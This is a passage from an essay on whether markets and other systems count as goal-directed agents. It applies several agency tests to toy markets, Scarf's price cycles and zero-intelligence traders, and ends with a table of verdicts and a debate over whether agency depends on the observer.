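Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the main economic problem is how to use knowledge scattered among many people. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows about temporary opportunities. A central planner would have to work from statistics, which leave out such details.

In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a profitable new use for it. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. People then use less tin, and others start producing substitutes, although most of them never learn why tin became scarcer. Hayek compared them to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. He wrote that "the whole acts as one market" because what each member can see overlaps with what others see, although no member can see all of it.

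Hayek thought that a single mind with all the relevant information might have arrived at the same solution as the market. This makes markets a difficult case for tests of agency, because a market may reach a solution that an agent could have reached, even though no one in the market worked it out.

### Eight people and four units

In a small example, four buyers each want one unit of a good, which they value at 10, 8, 6 and 4 dollars. Four sellers each own one unit, which they value at 3, 5, 7 and 9 dollars. Everyone trades only at a profit. The price rises by a dollar when buyers want more units than sellers offer, and falls by a dollar when they want fewer.

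| Price | Units wanted | Units offered | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.50 | 3 | 1 | 5.50 |
| 5.50 | 3 | 2 | 6.50 |
| 6.50 | 2 | 2 | 6.50 |
| 7.50 | 2 | 3 | 6.50 |
| 8.50 | 1 | 3 | 7.50 |

Any price between 6 and 7 dollars balances this market. The two buyers who value a unit most then buy from the two sellers who value theirs least, so the units end up with the people who value them at 10, 9, 8 and 7 dollars. The total value rises from 24 to 34 dollars. None of the other 69 ways to divide the four units among the eight people reaches that total.

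The example also reproduces Hayek's point about tin. The price rises to 7.50 whether the seller who values the good at 3 drops out or a second buyer who values it at 10 arrives. In both cases, the seller who values the good at 7 starts selling, without needing to know which change occurred.

If we rank the 70 allocations by total value and treat them as equally likely, the market's optimization power is log₂ 70, or about 6.1 bits. Ranking them instead only by how many buyers get a unit lowers the score to 0.4 bits, because 53 of the 70 are then at least as good as the market's allocation.

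The price rule passes Flint's basin test. All ten starting prices from 0.50 to 9.50 lead to 6.50, so the rule scores log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits.

### Traders who bid at random

The score of 6.1 bits compares the market with a random allocation of the units. A more demanding baseline keeps the market but removes the traders' intelligence. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers in a double auction, where buyers and sellers can both announce prices at any time. The programs could not buy for more than the good was worth to them or sell for less than it cost them. With only this restriction, the auctions achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. Gode and Sunder concluded that this efficiency came largely from the auction's structure and did not depend on the traders'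 motivation, intelligence or learning.

We can calculate what similar traders would do in the market with eight people. Suppose a random buyer and a random seller meet at each step. The buyer bids a random amount between zero and what the good is worth to that buyer, and the seller asks for a random amount between what it is worth to that seller and 10 dollars. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, they trade and leave. When no profitable trades remain, the traders have achieved 92% of the possible gains on average, and they have reached the best allocation 46% of the time. Against this baseline, reaching the best allocation scores only 1.1 bits.

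Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the market's efficiency comes mostly from the restriction against losing trades, which is not part of the auction. Gode and Sunder call this restriction a budget constraint, but a buyer may have far more money than the good is worth to them. The organizers of a real auction don't know what the good is worth to each buyer and have no reason to stop a buyer from overpaying. A trader who refuses every losing trade is already pursuing a goal in a minimal way.

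The small market supports their objection. If buyers and sellers both name random prices between 0 and 10 dollars and keep trading until nobody is left, all four units change hands. The buyers value them at 28 dollars in total and the sellers at 24, so the trades gain 4 dollars, which is 40% of the possible gains. If the traders refuse to trade at a loss, this rises to 92%.

Gjerstad and Shachat also dispute the claim that prices converge when traders bid at random. The typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 in the simulations, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. They compare this to a wheat market where one buyer pays 624 dollars for a contract, the next pays 371 and a third pays 736, day after day. When they gave simulated traders a simple way to learn which offers others would accept, based on past bids and trades, the standard deviation fell to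 1.74. So a market of random traders can distribute goods well, but its prices don't settle as the basin test requires.

The auction's rules still matter. Gjerstad and Shachat describe a 1948 experiment in which Chamberlin let people meet at random and negotiate in pairs. Prices were volatile, and the traders missed much of the possible gain. When Smith made all offers and trades public in 1962, prices quickly approached the level at which supply equaled demand. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicates Gode and Sunder's results and finds that they depend crucially on a previously unnoticed assumption about the auction's rules.

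### Prices that run away or go round in circles

The price rule works in the market with eight people because a higher price reduces the gap between demand and supply. With several goods, the rule may not work. Suppose Ann owns 18 apples and always eats four apples with each banana, while Ben owns 18 bananas and always eats four bananas with each apple. If each apple and each banana costs a dollar, Ann and Ben together want exactly 18 of each.

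Now suppose apples cost two dollars. Ann's apples are worth 36 dollars, which she spends on 16 apples and 4 bananas. Ben's bananas are worth 18 dollars, which he spends on 3 apples and 12 bananas. Together they want 19 apples and 16 bananas. The higher price has made Ann richer, and she spends most of her money on apples, so apples are in short supply and the rule raises their price again. Bananas keep getting cheaper until they are free and Ben can't afford any apples. If bananas start out as the more expensive fruit, the reverse happens.

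The market therefore has two end states that attract prices, with one of the fruits free in each. It passes the basin test for these two end states, but not for the balanced prices that the rule is supposed to find.

This can't happen if all goods are gross substitutes, which means that raising the price of one good increases demand for every other. Prices then always converge, and *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium* (Scarf, 1960) describes the proof of this as the most important result about stability known at the time. Apples and bananas are not gross substitutes for Ann and Ben, because they want fewer bananas when apples become more expensive.

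Scarf then gave the first examples of markets where prices never settle. In the simplest, three people each own one unit of a different good, which Goeree and Lindsay call apples, bananas and coconuts in *Market design and the stability of general equilibrium*. The apple owner wants apple and banana in equal amounts, the banana owner likewise wants banana and coconut, and the coconut owner wants coconut and apple. Each price changes at a rate equal to the excess demand for that good, which is the amount people want minus the amount available.

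Supply matches demand in all three markets only when the three prices are equal. Suppose the apple costs 2 and the others cost 1. The apple's owner is rich and wants more banana, so demand for banana exceeds supply by a sixth of a unit and its price rises. That makes the banana's owner richer, which later drives up the price of coconut, and the coconut's owner then drives up the price of apple again.

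Scarf proved that this never ends by showing that the sum of the squares of the prices and the product of the prices both stay constant as prices change. If the squares add up to 3, the product is 1 when all the prices are equal and less than 1 otherwise. A market that starts with unequal prices therefore always has a product below 1, so its prices can never become equal.

A cycle can count as a target, but this market still fails the basin test. A nudge usually moves its prices to a different loop, where they stay, as happened with Flint's satellite. Scarf's more complicated examples have limit cycles, and a market passes the test if its prices return to such a cycle after being disturbed.

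Scarf suggested that real markets may be unstable in this way, that the price rule may be wrong, or that real people's preferences and possessions may not differ in the ways the examples require. *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004) later reported laboratory double auctions with human traders. Average prices cycled or converged as Scarf's model predicted, and the cycles ran in the predicted direction.

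Goeree and Lindsay replicated the cycles, then changed how the market set prices. Each participant submitted a schedule of how much they would buy at various prices, and a computer used the schedules to find prices that balanced the market. In theory, their method reduces the sum of the squared excess demands by a factor of about 7.4 in each unit of time, whatever the starting prices. In the experiments, prices converged quickly. *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example* (Kumar and Shubik, 2004) likewise finds that the same balanced prices can be stable under one price rule and unstable under another. So the result of the basin test can change with the price rule, even when the goods and the traders' preferences stay the same.

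### Does a market choose like one person?

Ann and Ben's market also shows why it is hard to attribute a single goal to a group of traders. Suppose foreign merchants offer to buy or sell any amount of fruit at fixed prices. When apples cost two dollars and bananas cost one, Ann and Ben together choose 19 apples and 16 bananas, for 54 dollars. They could have had 16 apples and 19 bananas for 51 dollars. When the merchants swap the prices, Ann and Ben choose 16 apples and 19 bananas for 54 dollars, although 19 apples and 16 bananas would now cost only 51.

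A single shopper who did this would be inconsistent, preferring the first basket to the second and then the second to the first. Economists call the rule against such reversals the weak axiom of revealed preference. Ann and Ben each satisfy it, but their combined purchases violate it.

Suppose an observer applies the agent-or-device test to a record of which of the two baskets Ann and Ben choose on 20 occasions, ten at each set of prices. Any fixed preference between the baskets predicts only ten of the choices, so the agent description gives the record a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million, however many such preferences are on the list. A rule that depends on which fruit is more expensive predicts every choice, and the device description gives a probability of 1 in 121. The test therefore favours calling the pair a device by about 32,000 to one, even though Ann and Ben each have a simple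 goal.

Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s that such problems are general. Kirman explains that only three properties of an individual's excess demand are certain to survive when we add up many individuals:

1. It changes continuously as prices change.
2. Its total value is zero, because people pay for what they buy with what they sell.
3. It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing.

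Debreu showed that for any function with these properties and any minimum price above zero, there is a group of ordinary consumers whose total excess demand matches the function at all prices above that minimum. Since the price rule follows excess demand, prices in such a market can move in almost any pattern.

Some markets behave like one consumer. *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (Jackson and Yariv, 2018) summarizes an older result by Gorman on when total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided among people. Essentially, either everyone has the same preferences and spends their money in the same proportions whether rich or poor, or everyone's preferences are quasi-linear, which means that the amount of money a good is worth to them doesn't depend on how rich they are. The market with eight people is of the second kind, so it acts like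 a single agent that maximizes total value in dollars, which makes it a misleading guide to markets in general.

Jackson and Yariv prove a further limit, which applies when a representative is supposed to have the same type of preferences as the people it represents. If each member of a group has a fixed aversion to risk, but some are more cautious than others, the caution in the group's average preferences changes with the size of the reward, even though no member's does.

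Kirman argues that economists should abandon the widespread practice of modelling all the consumers in an economy as one "representative" consumer. Even if this consumer's choices match the group's, they may stop matching after a change in policy, because the policy affects people differently. Kirman also cites an example by Jerison in which the representative consumer prefers one situation to another, although everyone it represents prefers the second. Predicting a group's purchases with a utility function therefore doesn't show what anyone in the group wants.

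### When raising the price has the opposite effect

In Ann and Ben's market, the price rule is like a thermostat whose heater has been replaced with a cooling machine. Raising the price of apples increases the shortage, but the rule keeps raising the price. An agent that wanted balance and knew how Ann and Ben respond would lower the price instead, which would bring the two prices back together. The price rule fails the adaptation test because it doesn't change when its effects do.

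The goal-directedness score, MEG, does not detect this failure, just as it did not detect that the thermostat was wired backwards. In the market with eight people, the rule always moves an unbalanced price towards balance, and in Ann and Ben's market it always moves unequal prices further apart. Both patterns are perfectly predictable from the goal of balance, so MEG gives both the maximum score. The formula of Everitt and colleagues, by contrast, gives 1 in the first market and −1 in the second.

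A firm, which Kenton and colleagues gave as an example of an agent, does better on the adaptation test. Suppose a firm can make any number of units for 3 dollars each and is the only seller to four buyers, who value a unit at 10, 8, 6 and 4 dollars. It earns the most by charging 8 dollars, for a profit of 10 dollars on two sales. If the two highest values fall to 7 dollars, its best price is 6 dollars, for a profit of 9 dollars on three sales. But if the government set what customers paid regardless of the firm's posted price, the firm would have no reason to change that price.

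A market made up of such firms doesn't necessarily adapt in pursuit of a goal of its own. Suppose each unit sold in the market with eight people now causes $4 of pollution damage, all of it to outsiders. The traders still gain $10 from the two trades, but subtracting the $8 of damage leaves a total gain of only $2. A single trade between the buyer who values the good at $10 and the seller who values it at $3 would leave a total gain of $3. The traders make both trades anyway, because the damage doesn't affect their profits. The market responds only to what its members gain or lose, much as natural selection responded only to differences in fitness.

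As with the thermostat, the result changes if the system being tested includes the process that created it. When prices cycled in the double auction, Goeree and Lindsay designed a different way to set them. So the price rule and its designers can adapt as a system, but the rule alone can't.

The internal-search test of Hubinger and colleagues also gives different results for the parts of a market and the whole. A trader passes if she compares several offers and picks the most profitable one. The price rule compares demand with supply but never compares possible prices, so it fails for the same reason as the ordinary thermostat. Nothing in the eight-person market represents the total value of 34 dollars or compares the 70 allocations, so the market as a whole fails too, as we would expect from Hayek's description.

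### Markets that nobody can exploit

John Wentworth, who studies agency, analyzed markets in terms of exploitation. Suppose someone would pay a dollar to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a coconut, and a third to swap the coconut for the apple. A trader could keep taking their money indefinitely by repeating these trades. Results called coherence theorems imply, roughly, that any system nobody can exploit this way acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

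Financial markets are hard to extract money from, so Wentworth asked what their utility function was. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview with Filan, Wentworth says that they don't have one. The theorems that would imply one assume that a system's preferences don't depend on how it reached its present state, but a market's preferences may depend on that. Suppose the traders in a market together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and later hold 150 of each. They might then be willing to exchange the shares one for one, or only two for one, depending on which trades they made in between.

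This is possible because a market's total holdings don't show who owns what. Suppose some investors always keep two thirds of their wealth in Apple and one third in Google, and the rest do the opposite. If the groups are equally rich and both companies have the same number of shares, an Apple share costs the same as a Google share. If the group that favours Apple instead has four fifths of the wealth, an Apple share costs as much as one and a half Google shares. The market as a whole then values the companies differently, even though no trader's preferences have changed.

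This example shows only that the distribution of wealth matters. Wentworth makes the stronger claim that a market starting from one distribution can end up with different ones, depending on the route it takes. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares concedes that his own example doesn't establish this either, and reports that Wentworth thinks the economics literature contains examples that do.

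Wentworth concluded that a market resembles a committee in which any member can veto a change. Because everyone must accept each change, the market never returns to an outcome it has left. But it has no preference between many pairs of outcomes, and in those cases it stays where it is.

Soares replied that to have a utility function, a system must take guaranteed gains as well as avoid guaranteed losses, and that sensible traders would find a way to take those gains. Suppose an outsider offers a deal in which Ann loses 10 dollars and Ben gains 30. Ann would veto it, but if Ben pays her 20 dollars, they both end up 10 dollars richer. Soares also thought Wentworth had looked for preferences over the wrong things, because a market might have consistent preferences about who owns what even if it has none about the total amount of each good. In the earlier example, an observer who recorded Ann's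 and Ben's purchases separately would have found nothing inconsistent.

Wentworth later accepted much of this. *Why Not Subagents?* argues that the original model left out contracts. It describes two friends, John and David, who share a pizza and change the topping only if both agree. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but anchovy is David's favourite and John's least favourite. John would therefore veto a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto one from anchovy to pepperoni.

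They can both do better by agreeing in advance to give up these vetoes with certain probabilities. With the right probabilities, they get anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces some of their mushroom pizzas. More generally, the post argues that a group of utility maximizers can gain from such contracts until the group itself maximizes a single utility function.

The argument is a sketch, and the post lists several gaps. For example, people with different expectations about future offers may not find a contract that suits them all, and the contract may have to change as they learn more. The post also challenges economists who deny that markets have a representative agent. If they are right, someone could get rich by arranging the missing contracts and claiming gains that nobody has claimed yet.

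That is a good reason to look for such contracts, but it doesn't show that traders have already made them. Soares accepts that many real systems are worse at taking guaranteed gains than at avoiding guaranteed losses. Wentworth's original description therefore seems to fit existing markets better, while the later argument describes what they might become if traders could agree on enough contracts. Even then, the market's utility function would result from a bargain among the traders. If they had started with a different division of wealth, they might have struck a different bargain and become an agent with a different goal.

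## The choices that reverse the verdicts

None of the five cases gets the same verdict from all six tests. In this table, P marks a published verdict, and W marks one that follows from applying the test to a toy model.

| Test | Thermostat | Cap | River | Natural selection | Price system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization power | 3 bits (W) | 10 bits (W) | 4 bits (W) | 6.6 bits (W) | 6.1 bits (W) |
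| Basins | Passes (W) | Fails (P) | Passes (W) | Passes (W) | Passes (W) |
| Agent or device | Borderline (P) | No evidence (W) | Device (W) | Device (W) | Device (W) |
| MEG | Maximum (W) | Zero (W) | Maximum (W) | Maximum (W) | Maximum (W) |
| Adaptation | Fails alone, passes with designers (P) | Fails alone, passes with maker (W) | Fails (W) | Passes, but not for mean fitness (W) | Fails (W) |
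| Internal search | Fails (W) | Fails (P) | Fails (W) | Passes, disputed (P) | Fails (W) |

The cap has only one position here. Natural selection's optimization power is calculated by ranking populations by their number of defectors. The results in the last column are not all about the same thing. Optimization power is measured on the final allocation of goods among eight people, while the basin, MEG and adaptation verdicts are about the rule that moves the price. "Device" describes Ann and Ben's joint purchases.

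Only five of the thirty verdicts are published. Kenton and colleagues give both verdicts on the thermostat's adaptation, *The ground of optimization* rejects the bottle cap, and Hubinger and colleagues reject the cap but accept evolution. Orseau and colleagues also put the thermostat on the borderline, but informally, without a calculation. *There are meaningful distinctions between evolution and other processes* starts from Hubinger and colleagues' definition and warns against casually using evolution as an analogy for AI development.

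The nearest published cases to the river are a falling stone and a ball in a valley. Orseau and colleagues' test depends on how best to predict an object's path. They class the stone as a device, because "wanting to reach the ground" doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Gravity moves the ball too, but the ball passes Flint's basin test, which depends only on where the path ends.

The closest published equivalent of this table seems to be *Comparison of terms related to agency*, a wiki page that lists more than a dozen criteria and about twenty examples, including a thermostat, a bottle cap and evolution. It doesn't show which examples meet which criteria. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) judges seven systems, but only by its own framework's standards. The thermostat fails those standards because it only compares the temperature with a setpoint, without weighing what the difference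 means in its situation.

Even a single test can classify the same device in two ways. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* puts on/off thermostats in its lowest class, which is for systems whose input an observer could work out from their output. It puts "bang-bang" thermostats, another name for the same device, in the class above. The higher class fits the paper's definitions better, because knowing that a heater is on doesn't reveal the temperature. Neither class is high enough for agency.

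### Why moving the threshold doesn't help

Optimization power ranks the bottle cap first and the thermostat last, whereas MEG ranks the cap last and gives the other four cases the same maximum score per decision. These orders conflict, so the two tests can't be disagreeing only because they apply different thresholds to the same property.

Rescaling changes the scores but not their order. The thermostat has 3 bits of optimization power and the bottle cap has 10, so the cap passes any threshold that the thermostat passes. The cap scores zero on MEG, and if the threshold is low enough for it to pass, the other four cases pass too. The two tests can therefore agree about all five cases only if every case passes both tests or none passes either.

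Adding up MEG over many decisions doesn't help either. After twenty decisions the thermostat has 20 bits, and the cap still has none.

This conflict depends on describing the cap as having a single position. If it had many positions and only one sealed the bottle, the cap would rank first on both tests. So the ranking depends partly on how the observer describes the cap. Similar choices explain many of the other conflicts, and five of these choices can each reverse a verdict while everything else stays fixed.

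### The baseline

The clearest example is the water that flows from cell 9 of RIVER to the outlet. It scores 8 bits when the baseline is flat ground and zero when the baseline includes the slope. The water, the ranking of the cells and the time allowed are the same in both calculations.

*Draft: The optimization toolbox* proposes using the system's own average behaviour as the baseline. The score is the number of bits the system gains between its starting and final states, minus the average gain over many starting states. If all 16 cells are equally likely, water in cell 9 starts with 0.8 bits and ends with 4, a gain of 3.2. The average gain from all 16 cells is 2.8 bits, so the score is 0.4.

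This baseline can show that one journey achieved more than another, but not whether the river optimizes. The calculation compares the system with itself, so the scores must average zero over all the starting states, as they would for a thermostat or a person.

The optimization-power and basin tests agree about the bottle cap if optimization power measures how far the system has moved instead of how unusual its final state is. The gain is then the change in bits from start to end, without subtracting the average. A full bottle starts and ends with 10 bits, so the cap gains nothing, and the basin test also gives it zero.

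Optimization power and MEG can also agree about the river. If both compare each step with a coin toss, both score the journey from cell 9 at 8 bits. If the optimization power calculation keeps the slope and MEG uses the water's final position as its target, both give zero. The apparent conflict comes from removing the slope in one calculation and keeping it in the other.

### The system's boundary

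The thermostat fails the adaptation test when considered on its own but passes when its designers are counted as part of the system, although the experiment is the same. Abel and colleagues also use the thermostat to argue that whether a system is judged to be an agent depends on where an observer draws its boundary.

Using the same system boundary for every test removes some disagreements. A bottle cap alone fails both the adaptation test and the internal-search test, but a cap together with its maker passes both, because the maker adapts and compares possible shapes.

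The choice of boundary can also change the number of agents. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning program with two parts: a critic that predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor that takes the action the critic rates highest. In a detailed model, these are two agents with different goals, because the critic's goal is accurate prediction and the actor's is a high rating from the critic. In a model with fewer variables, the program is one agent. They accept both descriptions as accurate, but they report that their method makes a mistake in another example, where it treats a person and a robot with a shared goal as one agent.

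Some systems have no obvious part to draw a boundary around. *Draft: The optimization toolbox* suggests locating an optimizer by changing parts of a system and seeing which changes stop the optimization. It calls evolution a "non-localized optimizer" because if any one square mile lost all its life, life would spread back from the surrounding area.

### The outputs it could have produced

A sealed bottle cap's MEG score rises from zero to the maximum if the analyst lists "open" as a second possible position, even though the cap's behaviour has not changed.

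The same addition has the opposite effect on the agent-or-device test. In the earlier example with ten possible goals, it lowers the probability that the cap is an agent from one half to about 9%. Giving both tests the same list of positions therefore makes them disagree more. Neither test had any evidence with one position, but with two, one test treats the cap as perfectly goal-directed and the other treats it as a device.

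Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to list every possible value of a variable and to make sure no two can occur together. By that standard, a cap that can come loose needs at least two positions. But the advice doesn't determine how finely to divide the positions, and that choice also affects the cap's MEG score. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether their own method finds an agent.

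### Disturbances and deadlines

The basin test needs a list of disturbances and a time limit. If someone only moves the water, RIVER recovers within 15 steps. If someone digs a deep hole in cell 8, water from cells 8 to 16 no longer reaches the outlet.

A real river also carries sediment. If the hole holds 1,000 loads and the river drops one load there each day, the hole fills in less than three years, and water from all 16 cells reaches the outlet again. An observer will conclude that the river has recovered if they check after three years, but not if they check after one. Over thousands of years, the river might abandon that outlet.

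*The ground of optimization* suggests a time limit for a different reason. Any sealed system eventually runs out of usable energy and decays into a uniform mixture, so no system would pass if it had to stay at its target forever. The essay therefore counts a system as optimizing if it tends towards the target up to some time T. It doesn't say how to choose T, and that choice can decide whether the river passes.

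The adaptation test is less sensitive to the deadline here. An eroding riverbed fails the formal test over any period, although it may seem to be adapting if an observer waits long enough.

*Draft: The optimization toolbox* describes a way to avoid choosing a few disturbances in advance. Its example is a glider gun, a pattern in the Game of Life that repeatedly produces small moving patterns called gliders. An experimenter would flip each cell in turn, run the game for 1,000 generations and count the gliders. The post predicts that most flips would either make no difference or stop nearly all production, but it doesn't report running the experiment.

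In the Game of Life, every disturbance can be the same size, a change to one cell. Physical systems may have no common unit for disturbances. According to the post, a change in a particle's position may not be comparable to a change in its momentum. To compare disturbances to a river, someone would have to decide how much water must be moved to equal a hole in the bed.

### The rival descriptions

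Adding a sixth possible goal changes the agent-or-device test's verdict on the thermostat from agent to device. Verdicts also depend on the list of rules, and MEG's list in effect has only one, a uniform guess.

Suppose the agent-or-device test also had a uniform guess, equivalent to a coin toss for each reading or move, as its only device description. That guess would give the twenty thermostat readings a probability of 1 in 1,048,576. The agent description gives them 1 in 126, even with six possible goals, so the test would favour an agent by about 8,300 to one. For the river's 15 moves, the guess would give a probability of 1 in 32,768, and an agent description with ten possible goals gives 1 in 160. The test would therefore favour an agent by about 205 to one, instead of favouring a device by ten to one.

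The change also works in the other direction. If MEG compared the goal with the best simple rule, the thermostat and the river would both score zero, because the rule predicts their outputs as well as the goal does. The two tests therefore disagree about whether a goal has to predict better than chance or better than a rule, not about how the river behaves. They give the same answer when both use the same standard.

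### Conflicts that remain

Tests can still disagree when they share these choices. The planning thermostat with fixed predictions always produces the same outputs as the ordinary one, even when a cooling machine replaces the heater. A test based on outputs must therefore treat the two alike, whatever its baseline, list of goals or time limit. The internal-search test distinguishes them.

Tests of actual behaviour and tests of adaptation are easier to reconcile. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* suggests calculating MEG while deliberately changing the environment. Suppose half of a thermostat's decisions control a normal heater and half control the cooling machine, and an observer must assume the same level of competence when predicting both halves. The ordinary thermostat is always right with the heater and always wrong with the cooling machine. No single level of competence predicts its decisions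 better than chance, so its score falls from the maximum to zero. A thermostat that learns what the machine does keeps a score close to the maximum. These results match those of the adaptation test.

But the thermostat that reverses its rule after three steps without progress also gets a high MEG score, although it fails the adaptation test because it reverses even when its heater is disconnected. MEG can't detect that failure, because any system scores zero when its output has no effect. Changing the environment brings the tests closer to agreement, but doesn't make them equivalent.

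The conflict over natural selection is easier to resolve. If the goal is high mean fitness, the population of defectors has zero optimization power but the maximum MEG score. If we use the version of MEG that gives negative scores for doing worse than random, both tests count against the claim that the population is pursuing that goal.

The basin and adaptation tests can both be correct about the thermostat as they stand, because the basin test describes the room and the thermostat together, whereas the adaptation test describes only the thermostat's rule. Kenton and colleagues object that the basin test doesn't identify which part of an optimizing system is the agent. They doubt that retargetability can identify it either, since changing almost any part would alter the outcome. Not knowing which part is the agent may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether the room will stay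 warm, but deciding whether the thermostat is an agent requires a different test.

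## What the disagreement is taken to show

Some people conclude from these conflicts that agency depends on how an observer looks at a system. Others think it is a fact about the system that nobody yet knows how to test for. A third group thinks the word covers several loosely related things, so people were bound to disagree about borderline cases.

### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues argue for the first conclusion by going through their four conditions for agency: a boundary, a source of action, a goal and adaptation. They claim that an observer must make an independent and arbitrary choice before checking each condition, and they call the set of four choices a reference frame.

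Where a system's boundary lies can depend on the activity. In Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, the stick can count as part of what senses and acts or as part of the surroundings. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, while a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball doesn't, but a formal analysis depends on which variables the observer puts in the causal model. Goals can be found even for a rock, which could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. If a system gets a reward of zero whatever it does, everything it does is optimal, so that reward fits any behaviour. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A thermostat changes its output whenever the room gets cold, but it follows the same rule all winter.

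One critic of this kind of argument replies that some boundaries exist whether or not anyone draws them. The bonds inside a chair are much stronger than those between the chair and the floor, so any sufficiently detailed description of the two would include that difference. A defender of observer-dependence answers that finding the difference also requires a model of the world. That is true, but needing a model doesn't change how strong the bonds are. The critic's point helps an observer distinguish the thermostat from the wall, but it doesn't help them decide whether to test the thermostat alone or together with its designers.

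*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. This is a drawback of the view, though perhaps a small one, and it doesn't make the view mistaken. Speed is relative too. Someone walking forward at 5 kilometres per hour on a train going at 100 moves at 105 relative to the track, and everybody can agree on all three figures. Similarly, people who prefer different baselines for the river can still agree on its score against each one. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) takes this approach. Its measures depend on what counts as outside the system, how coarsely an observer describes its states and how far ahead the observer looks, so it compares systems only when these choices match.

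The comparison with speed is limited because physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and Abel and colleagues offer no such rules for agency. They leave a precise definition of frames to later work and don't settle how to choose a frame, although they mention predictive power as a possible principle. That principle would rule out attributing a goal to the rock, which, like attributing beliefs to the lectern, yields no new predictions. The choice of frame would then be less arbitrary than they claim. Their argument shows that every verdict depends on some prior choices, but it doesn't show that all choices are equally good.

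### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about goals. Their objections to MEG concern behaviour, but they don't expect looking inside a system to work better, because two systems can pursue the same goal through completely different mechanisms, and a goal can depend on things outside the system. A mouse may be looking for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow, and an astronaut on the way to the Evening Star is on the way to Venus whether or not she knows it.

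To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to identify from a network's weights which task the network had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network.

The experiment suggests that it is hard to tell which task a network learned from its raw weights. Arghal and colleagues had more success with a network's activity while it was running. The experiment doesn't show that there is no fact about which task a network learned, since anyone could probably find out by giving the network examples from both tasks and seeing which ones it classified correctly.

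In Rajcic and Søgaard's view, a goal-directedness score describes the fit between a system and the framework someone used to model it. They accept that such scores can be useful in practice if people state their assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions are reasonable. They would prefer to put systems in realistic simulations and study features such as persistence without first deciding what the goal is. They acknowledge that simulations go out of date as people find new uses for a system. Another objection is that an observer can't measure persistence without deciding what the system is persisting in. A mouse that gives up on one piece of cheese and runs to another has persisted in looking for cheese but not in pursuing the first piece, so the observer still has to decide how narrowly to describe the goal.

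### A mechanical fact without a definition

Filan holds the opposite view. In a later review of the bottle cap post, he wrote that it expresses the idea, which shapes his research, that "agency is a mechanical fact about the workings of a system". He added that, as far as he knew, nobody had yet found a mechanical definition that avoids his counterexamples.

One commenter on the post argued that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who don't understand them. Bubbles in boiling water appear, move towards lower pressure, grow, split and vanish at the surface. A similar description fits a bacterium that swims towards sugar, feeds, divides and dies. Hardly anyone worries about bubbles when turning off the stove, and the commenter thought this was because we know how they work and can make more whenever we like. If we understood worms as well as we understand bubbles, we might see them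 the same way.

Filan replied with the example of UCB, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. It calculates an optimistic estimate of each option's payoff and picks the option with the highest estimate. The estimates are less optimistic for options it has tried more often. Filan understands this algorithm completely and could reproduce it, but it still seems to him to be optimizing. This is a good answer to the claim that optimization disappears once we understand the mechanism, but it doesn't explain what the algorithm has that the bubbles lack.

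Another commenter tried to supply the difference by requiring at least two options, as well as the sensing and response to what is sensed that Demski looked for. Bubbles pass only if we say that they could have moved in another direction. The commenter was happy to leave that case fuzzy, but it means that even a definition based on mechanisms requires us to decide what the system could have done.

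Evan Hubinger explained why researchers want a mechanical definition in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). Training a neural network selects for particular internal workings, so it is hard to estimate how likely training is to produce an optimizer without knowing what one looks like inside. This is a reason to look for a mechanical definition, but not evidence that one exists. Wentworth's AXRP interview suggests that finding one may be difficult. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as making inferences and having goals, but their detailed models of it are huge systems of interacting quantities, as hard to interpret as the inside of a neural network. Someone could know the whole mechanism and still not know which part of it is a goal.

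### Questions that may have no answer

Flint rejects the question Filan wants to answer. According to *The ground of optimization*, people look for the part of a system that does the optimizing because they see themselves as having a central mind with central intentions and expect other things to have the same structure. But most optimizing systems, such as trees, have no centre, and Flint adds that human minds are less centralized than we think.

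Flint says only that the question has no answer "in general", which leaves room for answers about systems that divide easily, such as a thermostat and the air in a room. The argument is therefore a good reason to stop asking whether a liver is an optimizer, but a weaker reason to stop asking whether a thermostat is one.

Dropping the word "optimizer" also postpones the problem. *Defining optimization* treats agents as the more interesting class of optimizers, which then requires an account of what makes something an agent. Kosoy's requirement that agents learn is only one possible answer.

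### A cluster with fuzzy edges

The post *We are confused about agency* compares agency to life. Living things have much in common, including evolution, DNA and thermodynamic limits, but they survive by many different mechanisms. The post suggests that agency also takes various forms, which tend to solve common problems in similar ways.

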